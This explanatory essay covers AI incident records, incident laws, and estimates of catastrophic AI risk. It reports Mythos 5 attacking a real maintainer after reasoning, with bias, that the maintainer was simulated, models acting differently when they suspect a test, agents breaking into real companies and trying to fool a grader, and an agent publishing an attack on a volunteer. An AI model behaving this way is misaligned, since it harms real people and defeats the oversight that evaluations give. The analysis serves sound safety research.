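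This result looks worse than Anthropic's, where one clear sentence completely stopped the model from taking the original route. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output the model had read, before the model had committed to a plan. The institute put its corrections in a long summary, when the attack was almost ready. This explanation would fit the fading effect of Anthropic's reminders, but it is uncertain because the two studies used different tasks.

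Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest errors should sometimes favour the opposite conclusion, so this is good evidence of bias.

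Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all versions of Claude.

### Why tests before release missed it

Anthropic tests every model for misalignment before releasing it. But those tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its limits. They also didn't adequately cover runs lasting thousands of turns, and the Mythos 5 incident took almost 1,900 actions.

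Anthropic did have a weak warning sign. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released the version without the practice because employees found it much more usable.

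Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a wider range of such exercises to a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, and the released model averaged about 4.1. Anthropic still hasn't found a definite root cause. One possibility is that models train mostly in simulations and learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

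### When a model suspects a test

Newer Claude models did better in both organisations' experiments, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from models recognising that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this recognition may explain part of the improvement in Opus 5.5. That model never attacked in their main experiment, but it wrote more often that it might be in an alignment test.

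An invented example shows how much this could distort a comparison. Suppose an old and a new model would each attack in 40 percent of the runs they take to be ordinary work, and never when they suspect a test. If the old model suspects a test in 10 percent of runs and the new one in 70 percent, their measured attack rates will be 36 percent and 12 percent. The new model's rate is two thirds lower, even though it is just as dangerous in ordinary work.

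A model can also behave worse when it suspects that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 treated that suspicion as a reason to go ahead, since no real person would be harmed. A model might therefore misbehave in a simulation and be harmless in real use, or the reverse, depending on whether it thinks the test is of its hacking ability or its conduct.

Newer models aren't always better. In the institute's September test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Such results are also hard to interpret. In their October study, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the experiments based on the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

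They recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it is in a simulation. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 said the same thing while attacking real people. But the advice applies only to misconduct. To trust a good result, researchers need to know how the model would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test. One way to find out is to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario.

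## Recording and grading harm that has happened

Few AI failures get the scrutiny that Anthropic and the UK institute gave to Mythos 5. Most are recorded only as an entry in a database, and the main databases differ in what they record.

The AI Incident Database, run by a US non-profit, collects "harms or near harms" from AI systems in real use. It is modelled on aviation, where records of past accidents help prevent new ones. People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group them by event. By mid-November 2026 the entry numbers had reached 1828. In that entry, agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated staff.

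The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to find and label events in the news. The monitor labels an event an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, and a hazard if harm is only plausible. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

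The evaluator METR keeps a much shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), which held 44 cases in June 2026. It covers cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, whether or not anyone came to harm. METR began collecting them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs.

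### Why the counts are not rates

According to Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. The database doesn't measure how much people use AI or how many incidents go unreported, so the rise doesn't show that AI became more dangerous.

Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 150 the next, while use of AI grows from one billion tasks to three billion. If the database recorded 10 percent of incidents in the first year and 20 percent in the second, the true rate fell from 1 per million tasks to 0.25. If it instead recorded only 2 percent in the second year, the rate rose to 2.5.

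The count also depends on what an editor chooses to research. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes the 148 entries the database added from May to July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local news. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Our World in Data (2025) warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that the figures for past years keep changing as the database grows.

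Each entry counts once, however much harm it describes. Entry 1824 covers a Taiwanese romance scam in which a gang allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Entry 1825 covers a driverless bus hitting a stone wall in Japan, which injured nobody.

The OECD's software groups articles about the same event, but it also collects many articles that only report what someone said. Six of the nine newest entries in early December were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning in interviews that AI could cause human extinction. Another entry was Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which dates from 2025, so new coverage can make an old event look recent.

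METR's list has a different bias. Of its 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR chose the other 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests. Anthropic's share may be large only because it discloses more.

### What companies must report by law

Companies can choose what to tell METR, but some laws require them to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports of "critical safety incidents".

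| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | A death or serious harm to someone's health | A death or injury, if it follows from loss of control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with it |
| Harm to property | Serious harm to property or the environment | More than $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of event, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
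| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Only through the other categories |
| Fundamental rights | A breach of EU duties that protect them | Not covered |
| Deception without harm | Not covered | Covered if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
| Usual deadline | 15 days for high-risk systems, less for deaths and infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

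The EU's definition covers more kinds of ordinary harm than California's. If a chatbot led someone to suicide, that could be a serious incident under the EU's definition, but it probably wouldn't meet California's, because nobody would have lost control of the model.

California's law is better suited to one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard the law is to apply. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, and it is debatable whether the automated grader that the agents tried to fool was one of OpenAI's controls.

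Neither law covers most other near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts them, and the OECD files them as hazards. However, the OECD's hazard category includes both an attack on Greek ministries that defenders stopped and Musk's interviews. METR accepts harmless misbehaviour if the agent knowingly went against its user. The boat in CoastRunners would probably appear in none of these records, because it harmed nobody and there is no sign that the program knew what OpenAI wanted.

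### Grading the harm

The most obvious way to grade harm is by severity, meaning how badly an event hurts each person. The number of people affected also matters, as does reversibility, because a company can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't undo a death. Both laws use these measures in their thresholds. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, while the EU law counts disruption to infrastructure only if it is both serious and irreversible.

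None of these measures shows how much of the harm came from the system's own objective. One test is to ask how much harm would remain if the system had pursued exactly what the people responsible intended. In the romance scam, all the harm would remain, because the software did what the gang wanted. The bus swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and misjudged the space, so its error looks like a lack of ability. The agents that attacked Epoch's website did little harm, but they may be better evidence of misalignment than either of the other cases.

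The size of a database is therefore a poor measure of misalignment. In Atherton's grouping, 64 of the 148 new entries concern scams, political manipulation or sexual imagery, and most of those are cases of misuse. Only 11 are in the group that includes misbehaving AI agents, and that group also includes criminals who used AI to break into computers.

METR (2026) grades an agent's conduct instead of the harm it caused, using two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and deception is the steps it took to hide this. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier. Seven of the cases come from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7, so the model was probably grading some of its own behaviour.

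### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, turned it down. The programmer Simon Willison, who noted that the code was clearly AI-generated, recorded at the time that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

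Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions. He had also set this task aside for beginners, and spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken. The maintainers later decided the improvement wasn't worth making.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In a statement that Shambaugh published, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw, a program for running agents, and the operator switched it between models from several companies. The operator claimed that they mostly sent it short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and that they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared. The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but probably meant "did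 not", since they deny doing so in the rest of the statement.

A plain-English file set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down". Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it also had instructions not to "be an asshole" or leak private information. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared.

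Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 percent. He puts a 20 percent chance on the operator having ordered or approved the attack, and 5 percent on a person pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours. The post appeared eight hours after this activity began. The continuous activity is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't rule out a short message from the operator during those eight hours. Nobody outside has seen the agent's full logs.

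Even the 75 percent figure doesn't measure how likely misalignment is, because that depends on who wrote the combative lines. If the operator wrote them, the attack was a foreseeable result of careless deployment, but if the agent added them itself, its goals had drifted from what the operator wanted. Shambaugh suspects a mixture. The agent did break its one written rule, but the same file encouraged it to fight back.

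The harm was modest and fell mainly on Shambaugh, although he estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The harm was only partly reversible. The agent apologised but left the post up, and the news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Ars Technica retracted the article, which now has its own entry in the AI Incident Database.

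| Scheme | How the case fits |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Recorded as number 1373 |
| OECD monitor | Fits the definition of an incident, because the monitor counts damage to reputation as harm |
| METR's catalogue | Not among the 44 cases, and hard to include without knowing what the operator intended |
| EU AI Act | Probably not a serious incident, unless the attack breached a duty that protects fundamental rights |
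| SB 53 | Not a critical safety incident |

The schemes also disagree about who was affected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists Shambaugh, matplotlib's users and GitHub's users among those allegedly harmed, which could make a personal attack look like harm to millions. Four of the six reports in the entry are Shambaugh's blog posts. He has been open about his uncertainty, but a record that relies so much on one side of a dispute needs an independent check.

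On METR's scales, the case might receive a low grade for deception because the agent published the attack openly and sent Shambaugh the link. That is reasonable for a scheme that measures how hard an agent is to control, but the grade does not measure the harm to Shambaugh.

### What a proper investigation would need

AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026) calls attribution in this case "blocked" because nobody has reliably identified the operator. It also lists an OpenClaw agent that deleted emails belonging to a director of alignment at Meta and ignored her commands to stop. The usual explanation is that the agent lost her instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation. This is her own reconstruction, which nobody else has examined.

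After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed a more systematic way to investigate incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would determine what the agents did and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and check whether the company's planned fix would address it.

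This requires much more access than Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests retraining models with parts of the data removed, which would test OpenAI's four proposed causes directly. A full investigation could take months, so METR accepts that a narrower one might come first.

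Aviation investigators have advantages that access agreements can't give them. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of both airlines and the aviation regulator. Operators must notify it of accidents immediately, and it can take control of wreckage and compel people to provide evidence. An AI company can still decide whom to invite and what they may publish. Aircraft also carry recorders that survive a crash and registrations that identify who is responsible for them, but the MJ Rathbun case had no equivalent of either.

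Airlines record how many hours they fly, which lets investigators calculate accident rates. Pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, with some protection from penalties, and courts can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Without such protections, an AI company facing hundreds of millions of dollars in claims has good reason to disclose as little as possible.

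Unlike aviation investigators, AI investigators can repeat an incident many times with one detail changed. Anthropic, for example, could rerun Mythos 5's transcripts to see which facts affected its behaviour. This works only if the company keeps the exact model and the environment it ran in, and it would be difficult for an agent whose operator kept switching models.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is wary of passing new laws after every incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he argues that better monitoring and clearer civil liability may fix the immediate failures in testing. But he sees "no choice" but to build a system of accountability for agents that businesses release into general use. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents traceable to their operators, and liability would require that traceability.

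The European Commission may be the first regulator to use legal powers over the 2026 break-ins. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Bloomberg has since reported that formal investigations could open as early as December. Fines could reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

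The Commission could use these powers to obtain evidence that the companies would not volunteer. But it would be investigating whether the companies broke the law rather than why the agents behaved as they did, and the threat of a fine may make company staff less candid.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers these tests. The exemption is for work on a model before it goes on the market, and it excludes testing in real-world conditions. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, and the agents entered real companies' systems.

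## Estimating harm that has not happened

Even a perfect record of past incidents couldn't give the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. No AI system has killed a large share of humanity, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 26 percent a year, there would be about a 5 percent chance of ten years without such a catastrophe, so a ten-year record without one rules out only very high annual risks.

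The incident record also covers weaker systems than the ones people worry about. Engineers can estimate how often extreme floods will occur from the record of smaller ones, because the same rivers and rainfall produce both. The same method doesn't work for AI when the causes differ, as they do between a driverless bus hitting a wall and a machine escaping human control. Some incidents do help answer part of the question. The Hugging Face attack, for example, showed that agents may knowingly break the limits of a task.

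To estimate harm that has not happened, researchers survey experts, run forecasting panels and break the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe into steps. Some developers also publish reports on the risks of their own models.

### Surveys of researchers

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts emailed a survey to people who had published in leading AI venues. It counted 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15 percent. One version of its question asked about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, if 80 people in a group of 100 said 5 percent and the other 20 said 61 percent, the median would also be 5 percent and the mean 16.2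 percent.

The survey asked researchers for the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction, using four versions of the question. The median answer was 5 percent for three versions and 10 percent for the fourth, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to such outcomes. They also checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to reply than others, but this check can't show whether worried researchers within each group replied more often than the rest.

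Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees answered a similar question before an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend such events.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In March 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues) reported on a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries. When asked "What worries you most about AI?", only 3 percent named existential risk (RAI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is consistent with the earlier survey, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which they consider almost certain. So a median of 5 percent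 doesn't mean most researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

More recent surveys asked different questions. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) announced in June a study in which 272 experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from 2025 to 2030 if AI development continued on its current path. The estimates ranged from 12.8 percent for false information to 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. People could hold that policy view with very different estimates of the risk.

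### What individual researchers predict

In September 2026, Anthropic's Jacob Coxon warned publicly about the danger of AI, and several well-known researchers then gave their own estimates. The table combines figures from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
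|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated |

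These are estimates of different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers such a disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, whose figure is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

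### Forecasting panels

A panel can make estimates easier to compare by giving everyone the same definitions and deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The table shows the median expert's probability that AI directly causes such a catastrophe.

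| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Calculating a single figure also requires the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's earlier results, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress a 28 percent chance, which leaves 49 percent for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2 and 10 percent, the overall risk by 2100 is roughly 4 to 8 percent. This range is only a rough guide, because it mixes averages with medians, and one reader has argued that the institute misreported the answers about scenarios.

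The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Many of these events might therefore result from an AI system's inability to do a task or from human misuse, rather than from misalignment.

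The panel also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that they stay accurate for several years, but that evidence comes from questions whose answers soon become known. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave an AI catastrophe of the same size a 2.1 percent chance by 2100, and the median expert gave it 12 percent. On 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, both groups had underestimated AI progress and were about equally accurate, so the results don't show which group is right about the risk of catastrophe.

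Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format in which people give them. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith broke the argument that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps had happened.

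| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

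Multiplying them gives the overall risk:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent

The total changes in proportion to each probability. If the third probability were 10 percent, the total would be 1.3 percent, and if it were 80 percent, the total would be 10.3 percent. Small disagreements also compound across the steps. Lowering every probability by ten percentage points gives a total of 1.6 percent, while raising every probability by ten points, to a maximum of 100 percent, gives 12.7 percent.

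Someone who now considers the first two steps certain and keeps the other probabilities the same would get an overall estimate of 9.9 percent. Carlsmith had raised his own to more than 10 percent by 2022.

Multiplying the steps can also make the result too low. A person may forget to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, or may overlook routes to disaster that skip a step. The method is mainly useful for showing which steps the evidence affects. The 2026 break-ins make the fourth step somewhat more plausible, since agents collected credentials and access without permission, though they did far less damage than that step requires. The break-ins provide much less evidence about the fifth step, because the agents showed little sign of seeking lasting control. Thorstad's objections to Bostrom mostly concern these two steps.

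### What developers report

Some developers publish their own assessments of the models they use or sell. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic examined whether misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk very low but not completely negligible, and reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in a February 2026 report. Such reports draw on tests of how a model behaves, the limits on what it can do, and the safeguards around it.

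Unlike a survey, this gives outsiders an argument they can check for weak points. But "very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. The tests can also miss important behaviour, as Anthropic's did before it released Mythos 5.

### Russell's threshold

Stuart Russell thinks developers should have to do much better than this. Before releasing a system, they should show that the risk of losing control of it is below a fixed threshold. The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* describes how he made this case at a conference in Munich. People accept a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, he argued, because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. For extinction, people might accept one in 100 million, but some AI company chiefs acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten. Russell concludes that the companies are off by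 a factor of 10 million:

(1/10) ÷ (1/100,000,000) = 10,000,000

With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-100-million risk of extinction equals 80 expected deaths, while a one-in-ten risk equals 800 million.

The ratio compares figures that may cover different periods. The nuclear figure is for one year, but the company chiefs don't usually mean that extinction has a one-in-ten chance every year. If their figure covers a decade, it is about 1 percent a year. If Russell's extinction threshold is also yearly, the ratio falls to about one million, so the risk they estimate is still far above his threshold.

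Showing that a system meets the threshold is a harder problem. Testing alone can't show this, because a developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the risk per trial was below one in 100 million. Nuclear engineers instead combine the failure rates of individual parts. If three independent barriers each fail one time in 100, all three fail together one time in a million. But a capable misaligned system might find a way past several barriers at once, and then multiplying their failure rates would greatly understate the risk.

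Russell's standard may therefore amount to a ban on the most capable systems until researchers understand them much better. He would probably see this as a reason to build them differently. The standard also has a practical advantage, because regulators would only need to decide whether the developer had shown that the risk was low enough, not whether it was 2 percent or 20 percent.

### Bostrom's case for accepting a high risk

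Russell has accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. Nick Bostrom rejects this comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes.

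His simplest model compares never launching superintelligence with launching it immediately. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent. People would then live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when:

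(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

In the model, a risk of up to about 97 percent is acceptable because success would extend the average remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years. That is 35 times longer, so a one-in-35 chance of success is enough to break even. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

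### When waiting is worth it

People could also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of extinction falls by a fixed fraction each year, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. The best time to launch is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction from launching today, and r measures how quickly that risk falls. The other two terms are the yearly death rates before a successful launch (1/40) and after it (1/1,400). If the logarithm is zero or negative, launching immediately is optimal under the formula. The table shows the results for a starting risk of 50 percent.

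| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

When the risk falls by 20 percent a year, the first year of waiting reduces it from 50 to 40 percent. That year of waiting is worthwhile because the average person has only about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during it. Each later year reduces the risk by less, and eventually the reduction no longer makes up for the deaths that occur during the wait. When safety work barely reduces the risk, there is little reason under the model to wait at all.

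Bostrom then considers what else would change the best launch date. It usually moves later if people care less about the distant future, but it moves earlier if life after the launch would be much better. It also moves later for people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Giving extra weight to the old, sick and poor moves it earlier, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

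In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. This favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full release, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal danger, the best plan is to base the launch date on the results. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or the military, or become permanent.

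### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as the moral status of digital minds. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't accept this disclaimer. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first, since policymakers may act on it. Häggström also thinks most people's preferences differ greatly from the ones in the model. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

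In Bostrom's model, the highest acceptable risk is much lower for someone who also values humanity's survival after her death. Suppose a woman values that survival as much as 14,000 extra years of her own life, and expects humanity to survive without superintelligence. Launching superintelligence is then worthwhile for her only if (1 − x) × 15,400 > 14,040, where x is the risk that launching it causes human extinction. The highest risk she would accept falls from 97 percent to about 9 percent.

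Other critics add that a failed launch could lead to something worse than death, and that medical research might extend lives without the same danger. Bostrom includes medical breakthroughs in some of his models, and these justify longer waits. He has also replied that he would not, overall, endorse counting only existing people, but that governments are closer to doing that than to counting everyone who might ever live.

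Russell and Bostrom could agree that the risk was 10 percent and still reach opposite conclusions. Russell asks whether a company may impose that risk on everyone else, while Bostrom asks whether taking it would lengthen the average person's life. More accurate forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement. Häggström's point about consent is strong here because nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse surgery.

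### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose basing policy on these probabilities. In a 2024 essay, they argued that a trustworthy estimate needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, such as the physics that astronomers use to predict asteroid impacts. AI catastrophe has neither, they said, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

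Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New methods may arrive quickly, but organisations take much longer to build products, change how they work and trust a system with important decisions. They also distinguish capability from power, since a machine can be extremely capable without controlling anything important.

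Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company would not give a system as much control as Bostrom's paperclip machine has until the system had proved itself in less important jobs. A robot that stole paperclips from a shop because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. They therefore favour ordinary security measures, human control and a society that can recover from many kinds of failure over policies designed for one speculative disaster.

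In a follow-up guide in September 2025, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean that AI's effects will be small or predictable. That November, they published a list of points on which they agreed with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress soon becomes explosive. Both sides accepted that alignment is unsolved and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can would no longer be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years.

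Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about how slowly institutions adopt AI, so rapid progress in AI's abilities doesn't refute it. But it doesn't fully account for the 2026 break-ins, in which agents reached real companies during tests, before anyone had trusted them with an important job. AI companies also adopt their own models much faster than a hospital or bank would, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection there. Bostrom's treacherous turn is another difficulty, because a system that behaves well to gain trust could pass early jobs meant to test it. On the other hand, ordinary measures such as better isolation and monitoring would probably have prevented much of the damage from the break-ins, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

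The objection to precise probabilities is convincing, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on prevention, and treating an unknown risk as zero is also a judgement. It makes sense to prefer measures that help under many assumptions, such as secure testing and incident reporting, and to demand stronger evidence for costly ones, such as a long worldwide ban.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

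Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another objection, that a preoccupation with speculative disasters draws attention away from discrimination, invasions of privacy and threats to workers' rights. Companies may also prefer discussing distant dangers to discussing harms they could be sued for today.

The researchers in the 2023 survey didn't treat these concerns as alternatives. More than half thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the objection more directly in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

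Those experiments measured public concern. The objection is stronger for legislators' time and research money, which are limited. California's SB 53, for example, focuses on catastrophic risk and leaves out many present harms. But one law can cover both, as the EU's AI Act does.
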